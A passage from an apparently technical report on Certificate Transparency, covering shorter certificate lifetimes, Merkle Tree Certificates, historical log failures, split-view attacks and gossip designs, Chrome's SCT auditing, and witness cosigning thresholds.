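In April 2025 the Forum agreed to reduce the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 47, in stages between March 2026 and March 2029. Apple proposed the change in *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), and Google, Mozilla and the CA Sectigo endorsed it. CAs voted 25 to 0 in favour with 5 abstentions, and all four browser makers voted yes. Helme reports in *Shorter certificates are coming* that SECOM, one of the abstainers, supported shorter lifetimes in the long term.

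The ballot's main argument is that a certificate describes the facts on the day of issue and becomes less reliable as domains and keys change hands. Revocation does not solve this, because browsers often fail to get a certificate's status, whereas they enforce expiry dates very reliably. Shorter lifetimes also limit how long an attacker can use a false certificate that nobody revokes. However, they add entries to the logs, because a site that now renews once a year will need about eight certificates a year by 2029. Once the maximum lifetime falls below 180 days, no new certificate will need a third SCT under the present rules.

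The argument for giving browser makers this much control is that CAs had little reason to log voluntarily. Rescorla points out that logging was extra work for a CA and did not protect its customers, because an attacker could get a false certificate from a different CA. The rush before the 2015 deadline supports his point. Browser makers can also act for users, who have no vote in the Forum and no practical way to judge a CA or a log.

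Critics object that a few companies therefore decide which CAs and logs the web can use. In December 2023, Chrome accepted logs from only six operators, including Google. Rescorla argued that Chrome's checks made Google the guarantor that certificates had been published. Stark and colleagues acknowledge that the system might not have spread without Google and Cloudflare.

Ryan Hurst, who used to work on security at Google, replied to Rescorla that the requirements for logs had more to do with keeping the whole system healthy than with a need to trust the operators. Rescorla notes that users already have to trust a browser's maker, because it controls the browser's software updates and list of CAs. Commercial pressure also limits Google's power, since people would abandon Chrome if it blocked too many sites, and Google had to win over most CAs before it could enforce the rule.

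These replies answer the security objection better than the objection about power. A user who trusts Chrome takes on little extra risk by relying on Google's list of logs. But if Google rejects an operator's log, Firefox won't accept it either, because Firefox uses a list derived from Google's.

### Merkle Tree Certificates

SCTs will become much larger when websites adopt post-quantum signatures, which are meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Today's signatures can be as small as 64 bytes. ML-DSA-44, one of the standard replacements, has 2,420-byte signatures and 1,312-byte public keys. With it, two SCTs and the CA's own signature would add 7,260 bytes to a connection, according to *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Log entries would also grow, since each contains a public key and a signature, and shorter certificate lifetimes would increase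 the number of entries.

The draft standard by Benjamin and colleagues, who work at Google, Apple, Cloudflare and Geomys, makes logging part of issuance:

1. The CA checks the applicant as before, and then adds an entry to a log of its own that contains everything it issues.
2. It signs a checkpoint, which certifies that it issued every entry in the tree. One signature can therefore cover a large number of certificates.
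3. Other organisations, called cosigners, check that the CA is running the log correctly and add their signatures. Some also keep a copy of the log.
4. The site receives a certificate that consists of the entry's contents, an inclusion proof and the signatures of the CA and the cosigners.

To keep the proof short, the CA and cosigners can sign the top hash of a smaller tree within the log, covering only recent entries. Either way, the browser receives a proof of inclusion instead of a promise, and there is no merge delay. The browser still has to trust the cosigners to some extent, because a CA that colluded with enough of them could get signatures on a tree that nobody else had seen.

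Entries omit signatures and replace the site's public key with its hash, so they stay small whichever signature method the CA uses. Operators may also delete entries that expired long ago. Existing logs don't allow this, so they grow for as long as they accept certificates.

A certificate of this kind still carries several large signatures. After a delay, the site can obtain a second version for the same entry without signatures. Browser makers would periodically send browsers the top hashes of selected trees, called landmarks. The second version contains only a proof that leads to one of these hashes. For a tree of about a million entries, this proof would need at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A browser that has not received the relevant hash needs the version with signatures, so sites have to keep both.

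Google announced in *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (February 2026) that it was starting a programme to introduce quantum-safe certificates in Chrome. The Internet Engineering Task Force has formed a working group on the subject, PLANTS, and adopted the draft, according to the group's *PLANTS WG Chair Introduction*. Benjamin and colleagues issued another version in May 2026. Google and Cloudflare have been testing the design on real connections, and Feisty Duck's *Web PKI Reimagined with Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) reports that they planned to continue for the rest of 2026.

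According to Particle News' *Chrome Tests Merkle Tree Certificates to Prepare HTTPS for Quantum Threats*, Google plans to invite qualified operators of existing logs to help launch the first public Merkle Tree Certificates in the first quarter of 2027, and to settle the rules for CAs in the third. Chrome would then have a separate list of trusted CAs that issue only these certificates.

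## What happens when a log breaks its promises

Browsers that demand SCTs need rules for logs that stop working properly, because this happens fairly often. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Andrew Ayer, who runs a monitoring service called Cert Spotter, counted 23 failures between 2016 and 2025. Sixteen of them ended the log:

| What went wrong | Failures | Fatal to the log |
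|---|---|---|
| Promised entry missing from the tree | 6 | 6 |
| Missed merge delay | 5 | 0 |
| Outage of several days | 5 | 3 |
| Inconsistent checkpoints | 4 | 4 |
| Lost data | 1 | 1 |
| Inconsistent entry | 1 | 1 |
| Compromised signing key | 1 | 1 |

An operator can add a late entry or bring a server back, but cannot withdraw a signed checkpoint. Long outages matter because an operator could use them to hide mistakes. Chrome removed one log, Certly, in April 2016 for poor availability. Sleevi (2016) announced the decision in *CT News* on behalf of Chrome's team.

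Operators also close logs deliberately, which causes trouble if browser makers hear of it late. DigiCert announced the closure of its CT1 log on a mailing list meant for technical discussions, then shut the log down on 4 January 2022. On 10 January, *Retiring DigiCert Log Server (aka "CT1") in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2022) gave two weeks' notice of the log's retirement. So for nearly three weeks, Chrome accepted SCTs from a log that was no longer running.

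Outsiders often cannot tell an accident from an attack. A log run by the Chinese CA WoSign issued SCTs for certificates that were not in its tree. The operator wrote in *WoSign log failure to incorporate entry within the MMD* (2017) that either someone had stolen the log's key or its program had made an error. After checking the servers, the operator blamed the program. Chrome's team cannot verify such explanations, so its policy is to treat serious or sustained violations as if they were intentional.

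### The states of a log

Chrome assigns each log one of six states, which determine whether the SCTs embedded in a certificate count:

| State | Meaning | Do embedded SCTs count? |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Google is testing the log | No |
| Qualified | The log has passed and is on Chrome's list | Yes |
| Usable | Every copy of Chrome that enforces the SCT rules recognises the log, so CAs can rely on it | Yes |
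| Read-only | The log takes no new entries but still serves readers | Yes |
| Retired | CAs can no longer rely on the log for new certificates | If issued before retirement, and accompanied by an SCT from a qualified, usable or read-only log |
| Rejected | All the log's certificates have expired, or it failed its first tests | No |

If the bookshop's certificate contains SCTs from two logs, it keeps working when Chrome retires one of them, but the shop needs a new certificate if Chrome retires both. When a server instead sends SCTs separately as a connection opens, Chrome doesn't count those from retired logs, because the server's owner can replace them without replacing the certificate.

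During the Aviator discussion described below, Peter Bowen asked why Chrome insisted on one SCT from a working log instead of accepting any certificate covered by a retired log's last good checkpoint. Ryan Sleevi of Chrome replied that people might stop watching a disqualified log, and its operator could then backdate new SCTs.

### Aviator, 2016

On 16 October 2016, Google's automated monitoring showed that Aviator, one of Google's own logs, had exceeded its 24-hour limit for adding submitted certificates, known as the maximum merge delay. Some high-volume users had submitted more certificates over six hours than the software could add in time, and a safeguard against floods of submissions did not switch on. *Google Aviator incident under investigation* (Hadfield, 2016), published five days later, reports that the delay, normally about 1.5 hours, reached 26.2 hours. While trying to clear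 the backlog, Google's engineers also blocked some submissions for almost five hours without announcing it.

Chrome's team, which was separate from the team running the log, asked the public mailing list for advice. Sleevi saw a case for zero tolerance, partly because it would dispel suspicion that Google was lenient with its own logs. But all the late entries had eventually appeared, so a false certificate could have stayed hidden for only about two hours longer than the rules allowed. Rob Stradling, then at Comodo, feared that removing Aviator would discourage other organisations from running logs.

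Ben Laurie argued that nobody could comply with the policy, because a log flooded with valid certificates must either fall behind or reject some. Sleevi answered that an operator could reject submissions as long as the log stayed available 99 per cent of the time.

In November, Sleevi (2016) announced in *Concluding the Aviator Discussion* that Chrome would not disqualify a log for a single late merge. Google nevertheless closed Aviator to new certificates on 1 December to avoid the appearance of favouritism. Aviator's existing SCTs remained valid. Once a log is frozen, anyone can copy it and supply inclusion proofs that lead to its final checkpoint. Chrome was still developing its guidance on such judgments nine years later, when DeBlasio (2025), in *Update to Chrome's CT Log Policy*, announced new text on how the team assesses an incident's severity.

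### Venafi, 2017

Venafi, a company that sells certificate management software, lost its log because of a checkpoint that was online for about two minutes. The log last backed up successfully at 17:36 GMT on 28 February 2017, during an Amazon storage outage. Amazon's system later shut down the server automatically, and the recovery process loaded the old backup. At 22:23 the log published a checkpoint that contradicted its earlier history. Venafi noticed within two minutes, stopped the server and restored the correct data, but nine monitors had already received the checkpoint. Within two hours, Ayer (2017) reported in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* that the log could not provide a valid consistency proof between that checkpoint and the next one.

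Venafi replied that it had lost no certificates and had issued no SCTs between the two checkpoints. Laurie opposed disqualification if Venafi could show that every certificate was now in the log, because the log would then have met the intent of the system. Ayer objected that any monitor that came across the bad checkpoint would raise an alarm, and that excusing it would require a new system for revoking checkpoints. Ayer's argument prevailed, and Sleevi, in *Disqualify the Venafi CT Log*, set the cut-off for SCTs at 18:42 GMT on the day of the outage, the time of the last good checkpoint.

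Testing mistakes ended other logs in the same way. In May 2016, Edgecombe submitted a certificate to a test log run by Izenpe, a Spanish CA. The SCT he got back was also valid for Izenpe's real log, which did not contain the certificate. He reported this in *Izenpe test and production logs use the same key* (Edgecombe, 2016), and four days later *Upcoming CT Log Removal* (Sleevi, 2016) announced that Chrome would remove the log. In November 2020, the Chinese CA TrustAsia accidentally connected a test server to its production system. *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs* (Ayer, 2020) reported the resulting contradictory checkpoints within hours, and Chrome retired the affected logs.

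### CT2, 2020

On the evening of 2 May 2020, an attacker broke into the servers of DigiCert's CT2 log through a flaw in Salt, the program DigiCert used to manage them. DigiCert found the intrusion the next day, and Rowley (2020) disclosed it within hours in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*. The attacker was running other services on the machines and did not seem to realise that the log's signing key was accessible. DigiCert had no proof that the attacker had not touched the key, so it assumed the key was compromised.

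A proof from the tree could not have revealed that the key was stolen, because signatures made with a stolen key are identical to the operator's. The attacker could have used the key to sign SCTs for certificates that nobody would ever publish. Within three days, *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* (O'Brien, 2020) announced that Chrome would retire CT2 on 19 May. Rejecting the log outright would have made millions of certificates fail.

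Chrome continued to count SCTs dated up to when CT2 stopped accepting entries, about a day after the break-in. O'Brien explained that an earlier cut-off would have broken legitimate certificates without protecting anyone. Chrome would still require an SCT from another log in good standing, so a forged one from CT2 would not be enough for it to accept a certificate.

### Yeti 2022

At 01:02 UTC on 30 June 2021, Cert Spotter raised an alarm about Yeti 2022, another DigiCert log, because the tree it had rebuilt from the first 65,569,149 entries had a top hash that did not match the log's checkpoint. Ayer recounts in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) that he reported the alarm the next morning and traced the fault to a single entry later that day. Chrome's team had also noticed problems. After DigiCert said that one bit had changed before it signed the checkpoint,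 Ayer flipped each bit of the entry's correct hash in turn until he found the altered hash used in the tree. The likely cause was a hardware fault or a cosmic ray.

DigiCert could not repair the log because finding a certificate that produced the altered hash is computationally infeasible, and it could not replace a checkpoint it had already published. Ayer told the mailing list that an auditor checking the SCT for that entry would look for the correct hash and never find it. DigiCert made the log read-only, and browser makers prepared to stop relying on it. DeBlasio (2022) reports in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome* that two more logs in the series, Yeti 2022-2 and Yeti 2023, suffered unrecoverable database failures the following year.

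### Why each log covers a range of expiry dates

Yeti 2022 accepted only certificates that expired in 2022. Google had logs of its own that were not divided by expiry date, and it planned to close them to new entries during 2019. In 2020, Chrome began requiring every new log to cover a limited range of expiry dates.

Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* explains that logs are divided by certificate expiry date to control their size and to make the system easier to change. An undivided log always contains certificates that are still in use, so its operator never has a convenient time to close it, whereas all the certificates in a divided log have expired by a known date. In January 2026, *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes* (McPherrin, 2026) announced the shutdown of Let's Encrypt's older-style logs for 2025, which Chrome had already moved to "rejected". Dividing logs also limits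 the damage from a failure, since a corrupted log for 2022 does not affect certificates that expire in 2023.

Many operators now divide their logs by half-year. On 1 November 2026, the Geomys log for the second half of 2026 held 1.03 billion entries, and the one for the second half of 2028 held 70,730.

The ranges have also caused mistakes. In May 2025, DigiCert's logs accepted certificates that expired after the dates DigiCert had published. Apple's software checks those dates, so it refused the SCTs and the certificates failed. SSLMate, Ayer's company, noticed because Cert Spotter makes the same check. Chrome does not check the dates, which mattered in January 2026, when Geomys closed its log for certificates expiring in the second half of 2025 while Chrome still listed it as usable. In *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (Valsorda, 2026), Ayer warned that Chrome needed to retire the log as soon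 as possible.

An AI agent's record of a purchase has no expiry date, so a log of such records would need a different rule for when its operator may close it.

### Failures in 2025 and 2026

Three DigiCert logs failed together in March 2025. Google told DigiCert on 17 March that it was missing merge deadlines, but DigiCert's engineers looked the next day and saw no major problem. By 27 March, Chrome's sample checks were regularly finding broken promises from two of the logs, and Chrome's team asked DigiCert to stop accepting certificates. The third log, Nessie 2025, was also missing entries.

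*DigiCert working to address log issues* (Blevins, 2025) attributed the failures mainly to databases too small for the growing number of certificates. DigiCert's systems had sent alerts about Nessie, but nobody acted on them until 31 March, which Blevins blamed on too many alerts, gaps in training and unclear responsibility. A fourth log, Yeti 2025, had by then reached 1.25 billion entries, more than DigiCert had ever tested. Chrome's team hoped to keep it running until July because DigiCert had no other log for certificates expiring in the first half of the year. *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2025) announced the log's retirement on 9 July after unrecoverable errors.

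Ayer recommends that logs store a signed checkpoint before returning an SCT, keep their data in tiles and guard against configuration mistakes. He estimates that these measures would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures. Sunlight already does all three, but newer log programs have had their own bugs. Valenta traced the missing tiles in Cloudflare's static logs to a change in how the program recovered from a failed write. If reloading the log also failed, the program kept running in a bad state. Cloudflare's monitor detected the problem but sent no alert. In September 2025, a bug in TesseraCT put incorrect data into the tree of a log run by IPng. *Retire halloumi2026h2* (van Pelt, 2025) records that the log was retired two weeks after IPng launched the family of logs it belonged to.

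Several later incidents affected the systems around the tree. TrustAsia suspended submissions to a log in December 2025 but found no corruption in its tree (Yang, 2025, *TrustAsia CT log hetu2027 suspending submissions certificate*). Another IPng log began returning errors in March 2026 when its anti-spam database stalled (van Pelt, 2026, *halloumi2026h1 issue*). In April, Sectigo rebuilt a corrupted database index, but the new index also showed signs of corruption (Stradling, 2026, *Elephant2026h1 index corruption and repair*).

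Poor availability also persists. Cloudflare Radar's *Certificate Transparency for Sectigo 'Tiger2026h2'* shows average uptime of 93 per cent over 90 days for a log with 1.5 billion entries. This figure comes from Cloudflare's monitor, and Google's measurements may differ.

### Accidents, attacks and spare logs

Only one of the 23 log failures Ayer counts, the break-in at CT2, was an attack. He attributes six to software that returned SCTs before adding the entries, and suspects the same cause in four unexplained cases. Unsuitable storage caused another six, and cosmic rays caused two. The rest came from faulty configuration, manual administration and an operator's lack of resources. The tally includes only failures that someone detected, so it is weak evidence about deliberate fraud, which a dishonest operator would try to hide from monitors.

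Websites kept working through most of these failures because their certificates had SCTs from several logs. When Chrome retired CT2, every certificate with an embedded SCT from CT2 also had one from another qualified log. Longer-lived certificates need more SCTs because their logs have more time to fail, and three-year certificates needed five when browsers still allowed them. The SCTs must also come from logs run by two different operators, which helps when one company's logs fail together, as DigiCert's did in 2025.

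If a log's SCTs are invalid from the start, a certificate that relies on them may have too few valid SCTs, and spare logs do not help. In March 2023, Sectigo's Sabre log signed SCTs with the wrong key. Jeremy Rowley of DigiCert found about a dozen CAs with affected certificates and complained in *Upcoming Sabre CT Log Maintenance Window (switch to Trillian)* (2023) that nobody had told the CAs why the certificates might be failing in Chrome. Chrome's team treated the incident as a period of reduced availability.

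If all the logs behind a certificate fail, its owner has to replace it early. Ayer considers this the least likely reason to replace a certificate early, since CAs have sometimes had to revoke every active certificate they had issued because of their own mistakes. Feisty Duck is more worried, because five organisations run the logs that record most of the world's certificates, and it is unclear whether the remaining logs could cope if several failed at once.

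## Split views and the attempts to detect them by gossip

Monitors caught accidents such as Venafi's because the log served its bad checkpoint to anyone who asked. A dishonest operator would use a split view to show a false certificate only to the victims and give monitors a log without it.

### How the attack works

Suppose a government wants to intercept the bookshop's customers and has the help of a CA and two log operators. The attack has four steps:

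1. The CA signs a false certificate for the bookshop's domain, and both operators return SCTs for it.
2. Each operator makes a second copy of its log. It adds the false certificate to one copy only, and adds all later genuine submissions to both.
3. The government intercepts a customer's connection and presents the false certificate. The browser finds two valid SCTs and opens the page.
4. If the customer's software asks either log for proof, the operator answers from the copy with the false certificate. Monitors, including the bookshop's, get the other copy.

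Suppose an operator copies a log with 1,000 entries, then adds a false certificate as entry 1,001 in the victims' copy and a genuine one in the monitors' copy. Both copies extend the same 1,000 entries, so the operator can give each group a valid consistency proof from the old checkpoint. The inclusion proof for the false certificate is also valid, because the certificate is in the victims' tree. Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020) point out in *Think Global, Act Local* that an operator can always do this to readers who hear only from the operator, by running a separate, well-behaved log for each of them.

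The operator can never merge the two copies, because a tree that extended both would need both certificates at position 1,001. It must therefore keep serving the same copy to anyone who holds a checkpoint from it, even after the interception has ended and the customer has taken the laptop abroad. David Mazières and Dennis Shasha described this property in 2002, in work on storing files on untrusted servers, and called it fork consistency. A server that has shown groups of users different histories cannot later reunite those groups without detection.

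If signed checkpoints from the two groups give different top hashes for the same number of entries, they prove the operator's guilt. If the numbers of entries differ, someone also has to ask the operator for a consistency proof, and the operator may not answer. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues, 2015) suggests that other participants then repeat the request, because one unanswered request could be an ordinary outage.

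Dishonest operators also have the easier option of signing the SCTs and leaving the false certificate out of every copy of the log. All readers would then see the same log, so comparing checkpoints would reveal nothing. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, calls this an omission attack. To detect it, someone has to take the SCT that a victim received and look for the certificate in the log.

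### Designs for gossip

Gossip is the exchange of checkpoints or SCTs between parties to detect split views. The 2013 standard recommended that clients exchange checkpoints but left the method to a later document. *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018), the IETF's draft of that document, proposed three methods.

With SCT feedback, a browser saves the certificates and SCTs it receives from a site and sends them back to the same site on later visits. The site passes them to auditors, who look for the certificates in the logs. The site learns little about the visitor that it did not already know. During an attack, the evidence would go to the attacker, so the browser keeps resending it. If the interception ends, the real site can then receive the false certificate. This method can expose omissions as well as split views, and it shows which site the attacker impersonated. A server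 that handles 10,000 domains would need several hundred megabytes of storage for it.

With checkpoint pollination, browsers leave checkpoints at the sites they visit and pick up those that other visitors left. Auditors also collect them and ask the logs for consistency proofs. This exposes a split view if a checkpoint from the victims' copy of the log reaches an auditor, although the checkpoint alone does not show which certificate was false. A log operator could track a user by giving them a unique checkpoint. To prevent this, browsers would ignore checkpoints more than 14 days old and logs that issue more than one an hour, which leaves at most 336 checkpoints per log. Storing them for 20 logs would take less than 7 megabytes.

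Real logs issue checkpoints much faster than the draft allows. *SoK: SCT Auditing in Certificate Transparency* (Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues, 2022) reports that in November 2021, researchers at Google queried the company's Argon log for 2022 once a second and got a new checkpoint every time. Browsers that followed the draft would have ignored that log's checkpoints.

A user could instead send all SCTs and checkpoints directly to an auditor they trust. This needs no help from websites, but the auditor sees the user's browsing history. Nordberg and colleagues expected few people to accept that, and thought the method suited web crawlers and organisations that already monitor their own networks.

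Chuat, Ben Laurie and colleagues simulated a simpler design, in which browsers and sites send each other the largest checkpoint they have seen along with normal web traffic. If the checkpoints differ in size, each side asks the log for a consistency proof. The simulation covered a year of traffic in 112 countries, with one client in a thousand taking part. The extra requests to the log amounted to 8.6 per cent of the participants' HTTPS connections. This fell to 0.006 per cent when participants also passed on consistency proofs.

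About 70 per cent of participants in this second version had a checkpoint from the last day, compared with less than 22 per cent when browsers stored the SCTs they had checked but did not gossip. Storage was negligible for browsers and under 16 megabytes for a server. The simulation measured how well checkpoints spread, not how many attacks the participants detected. It also assumed that browsers request inclusion proofs from logs, which they do not do in practice.

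Meiklejohn and colleagues replaced gossip between browsers and sites with a small group of witnesses, independent parties that sign a checkpoint only if it extends the last one they saw. A client accepts a checkpoint once enough witnesses have signed it. If there are four witnesses and at most one is dishonest, three signatures are enough, because any two groups of three share at least one honest witness, who would not sign conflicting checkpoints. This prevents a split view instead of detecting it later. In a simulation of a system like Certificate Transparency, a checkpoint got enough signatures in about half a second, and a client downloaded between 17 and 44 kilobytes to collect them. Witnesses cannot detect an omission, though, because they see only checkpoints.

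*Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018) proposed moving gossip to the network, where network operators would passively collect checkpoints from passing traffic. A dishonest log operator would not know which networks were doing this, so it would find it hard to hide a split view.

### Why browsers did not adopt gossip

The IETF abandoned the draft. Rescorla wrote in a 2023 Educated Guesswork post that, as far as he knew, no browser had ever implemented gossip. One reason was privacy, since SCTs and requests for inclusion proofs both reveal which sites a user visits. A receipt from a log of AI agents' actions could also reveal whom an agent had dealt with.

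Even returning an SCT to the site it came from carries some privacy risk. An IETF reviewer pointed out in *AD Review* that a browser might receive an SCT at one location and send it back from another without the user revisiting the site. This would link the two locations. The next version of the draft prohibited sending SCTs in the background.

An attacker who controls the victim's connection can also block reports. Nordberg and colleagues wanted browsers to send gossip inside their ordinary encrypted connections to websites, so that blocking it would disrupt browsing too. But a blocked request for a proof looks the same as a network fault. An attacker could also flood a browser with other SCTs until it deleted the incriminating one to save space.

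Few parties had a reason to do the work. Browsers have no easy way to find and contact one another, so the designs relied on website owners to install new software. In their 2022 survey, Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues cite a measurement in which at most 0.015 per cent of domains had set up the addresses that SCT feedback needs. An IETF participant argued in a reply to the review that monitors already gave website owners the benefits of SCT feedback, but this holds only for certificates that the logs publish. Monitors can easily compare checkpoints with one another because they have no browsing history to protect, but this exposes a split view only if one of them has received the version shown to the victims.

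### Chrome's sample checks

Google also looked for ways to let Chrome check inclusion itself. It planned to send browsers fresh checkpoints through Chrome's update system, and in 2015 it proposed fetching inclusion proofs through the domain name system (DNS), whose servers already know which sites a user looks up. The DNS proposal still had privacy problems. For example, a browser might send its query hours after the visit through a different server, which would then learn of a site the user had not looked up through it.

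Google eventually chose to check a sample of SCTs against its own copies of the logs. Stark and Thompson (2020) describe the first version in *Opt-in SCT Auditing*, and DeBlasio (2021), in *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing*, announced its extension to most users. What Chrome sends depends on the user's setting for Safe Browsing, Google's service that warns of dangerous sites, as DeBlasio explained in 2023 in the discussion *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?* With enhanced protection, Chrome uploads the certificate, SCTs and site name for a small sample of connections. If the user has turned Safe Browsing off, Chrome checks nothing. With the default setting, it does a more private lookup:

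1. Chrome picks one of the certificate's SCTs at random and compares it with a stored list of up to 1,024 common ones.
2. If the SCT is not on the list, Chrome computes the leaf hash of the matching log entry and sends Google only the beginning of that hash.
3. Google returns the remainder of every leaf hash it knows with that beginning, and Chrome looks for its own among them.
4. If the hash is missing and Google should have it, Chrome uploads the certificate, SCTs and site name. Each browser can send at most three such reports in total.

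Tom Ritter, who co-wrote the gossip draft, objected to Google's plan to compare only 12 bytes of each hash, because an attacker could generate SCTs until one matched an entry that Google already knew. DeBlasio replied that the final length would probably be greater.

Chrome samples one connection in 10,000, as Chris Thompson of its security team confirmed to Ryan Lehmkuhl, a doctoral student at MIT, in *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome* (Lehmkuhl, 2024). If Chrome checks each exposure to a false certificate with probability p, the chance that it checks at least one of m exposures is 1 − (1 − p)^m. This assumes that the checks are independent and that nobody blocks the reports. With p = 1/10,000, the results are:

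| Exposures (m) | Chance of at least one check |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

An attack on the scale of DigiNotar's would therefore be hard to hide. If each of the 298,140 internet addresses in that case had represented one exposure in Chrome, Chrome would have made about 30 checks. But an attack on a single journalist would almost certainly go undetected. Repeated visits by the same person add little to the chance of detection, because Chrome keeps a record of which SCTs it has already considered.

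Stark and Thompson acknowledged that an attacker watching the network could improve these odds by identifying users who send reports and leaving them out of the attack, or by blocking the reports. Thompson (2020), in *Retrying and persisting SCT audit reports*, proposed resending failed reports, so that the attacker would have to control the connection for longer. DeBlasio told Lehmkuhl that the system was not effective against targeted attacks but worked well for detecting unintended faults. It had recently found that Sectigo's Sabre log for 2025 had issued SCTs for certificates that it did not add in time.

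Checking more connections would weaken users' privacy. Lehmkuhl calculated that the beginning of a hash often narrows the site a user visited to two likely candidates, because more than 95 per cent of page loads go to the million most popular domains. DeBlasio agreed that Chrome's team had overlooked this. He considered the loss of privacy small at the present sampling rate, but said it ruled out a higher one. He also said the rate would have to rise by several orders of magnitude to make auditing much more useful.

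Private information retrieval might allow such an increase. It lets a client fetch a database entry without revealing which one, but it takes a lot of computing. In one test that the 2022 survey cites, a server needed about a second to answer a query on a log of 268 million certificates, and the method required two companies to run identical copies without colluding. *ZipPIR* (2026) proposes a single-server version in which browsers submit SCTs in batches at fixed intervals so that the server can do some of the computation in advance.

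Treitz's formal analysis supports Google's choice of what to check. Treitz found that auditing SCTs can remove the need to assume that a log is honest, whereas gossip about checkpoints cannot. Chrome audits only a sample of SCTs, so this protection is probabilistic, and Treitz found that Firefox and Safari do not audit SCTs at all.

### Has anyone carried out a split-view attack?

There seems to be no documented case of a malicious split view in Certificate Transparency. Ayer counts four cases of inconsistent checkpoints and attributes none of them to an attack. Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues describe the misbehaviour behind earlier log removals as unintended. However, monitors and Chrome's sampling would probably both miss a split view that targeted a few people. Log operators who tried this would still risk exposure years later, because every SCT and checkpoint they gave a victim would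 bear their signature.

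## Witnesses that cosign a log's state

Witnesses are independent parties that cosign a log's checkpoints, and they can take the place of gossip. A client, such as a browser, can refuse any checkpoint that too few witnesses have signed. It checks the cosignatures without contacting anyone, so an attacker who controls its connection cannot bypass the check by blocking messages.

### What a witness checks

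Logs and witnesses can communicate through a protocol from C2SP, a community project that publishes cryptographic specifications. Under its *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, the exchange goes as follows:

1. The log's operator signs a new checkpoint, which also carries the log's name in the format that *Transparency Log Checkpoints* defines.
2. The operator sends the checkpoint to each witness, with the size of the last checkpoint that witness cosigned and a consistency proof from that size to the new one.
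3. The witness checks the log's signature and compares the stated size with its own record. If the sizes differ, it replies with the size it has, so that the operator can send the right proof.
4. The witness verifies the consistency proof. It refuses to sign if the proof fails, or if the log has produced a different top hash for the same number of entries.
5. Otherwise, the witness saves the new checkpoint in place of the old one and returns a cosignature that includes the current time.
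6. The client receives the entry, an inclusion proof and the cosigned checkpoint. It counts the cosignatures from witnesses on its own list and rejects the entry if there are too few.

The witness has to check and save each checkpoint as a single operation. Suppose it handled two requests at once, for 1,000 and 1,100 entries, and saved the smaller one last. Its record would go back to 1,000 entries, and the operator could then ask it to cosign a different continuation.

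A witness stores only one checkpoint per log and does not read the entries. *litewitness* (2025), a witness program, needs only a small SQLite database. A witness therefore cannot tell whether an entry is true. It also cannot check a log's history from before the first request it receives for that log, because it has no earlier checkpoint to compare.

According to *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, a timestamped cosignature means that the signed tree was the largest consistent tree the witness had seen from the log at that time. A single cosignature does not rule out a split view, because another witness may have signed a different version of the log.

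### How many cosignatures are enough

Suppose a client's list has n witnesses and the client requires k cosignatures. Two conflicting checkpoints would need 2k cosignatures between them. Only n witnesses can provide these, so at least 2k − n of them must sign both checkpoints. An honest witness never does this, so an operator needs at least 2k − n dishonest or compromised witnesses for a split view. With ten witnesses, the results are:

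| Cosignatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that may be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

If the client requires cosignatures from only five of the ten witnesses, the operator can get both versions accepted by showing each to a different half, even if every witness is honest. If the client requires all ten, one broken server stops the log from publishing anything the client will accept.

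Dishonest witnesses can cosign conflicting states of the log, and they can also do harm by refusing to sign. If k of n witnesses must cosign, withstanding f dishonest ones requires 2k − n > f, so that they cannot create a split view, and n − k ≥ f, so that the log can work without them. Both conditions can be met only if n is at least 3f + 1. With ten witnesses, requiring seven cosignatures therefore protects against three dishonest ones.

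This calculation assumes that everyone uses the same list. Suppose the bookshop's customers and its monitor each require signatures from seven of ten witnesses, but their lists have only six names in common. The operator could have three of the shared witnesses and the customers' other four sign the customers' version, and the remaining three shared witnesses and the monitor's other four sign the monitor's version. No witness would have signed both versions or broken the rules. Starting from identical lists, each shared name lost reduces the number of dishonest witnesses the operator needs by one.

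Monitors have to check cosignatures too, or the operator can show them a version of the log that no witness has seen. If there are n witnesses, clients require k cosignatures and monitors require m, the operator can show clients and monitors different versions only if at least k + m − n witnesses sign both. With ten witnesses and clients that require seven cosignatures, a monitor that requires nine instead of seven would raise the number of dishonest witnesses needed from four to six.

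An operator could also keep showing a monitor an old checkpoint while giving clients a newer one that covers a false entry. Design notes by Sigsum (2021), a project described below, explain that witnesses do not prevent this, because both checkpoints belong to the same history. Timestamps on the cosignatures help expose it, since a witness that has signed the newer checkpoint will not sign the older one again. Once seven of ten honest witnesses have signed the newer checkpoint, only three can still give the old one a fresh cosignature, so a monitor that requires four recent cosignatures would detect the problem. The C2SP protocol does not yet specify how monitors should obtain these cosignatures.

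### CoSi and groups of thousands

A longer list of witnesses makes collusion harder, but clients have more signatures to download and check. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) proposed CoSi, a protocol that combines thousands of cosignatures into one. It uses Schnorr signatures, which can be added together.

Each witness i has a private key xᵢ and a public key Xᵢ = G^xᵢ. G is a fixed public value, chosen so that nobody knows a practical way to work out xᵢ from Xᵢ. The witnesses form a communication tree with the log's server, the leader, at the top. A round has four phases:

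1. The leader announces the round.
2. Each witness picks a new random secret vᵢ and computes Vᵢ = G^vᵢ. The witnesses multiply these values together as they pass them up the tree, and the leader receives the product V.
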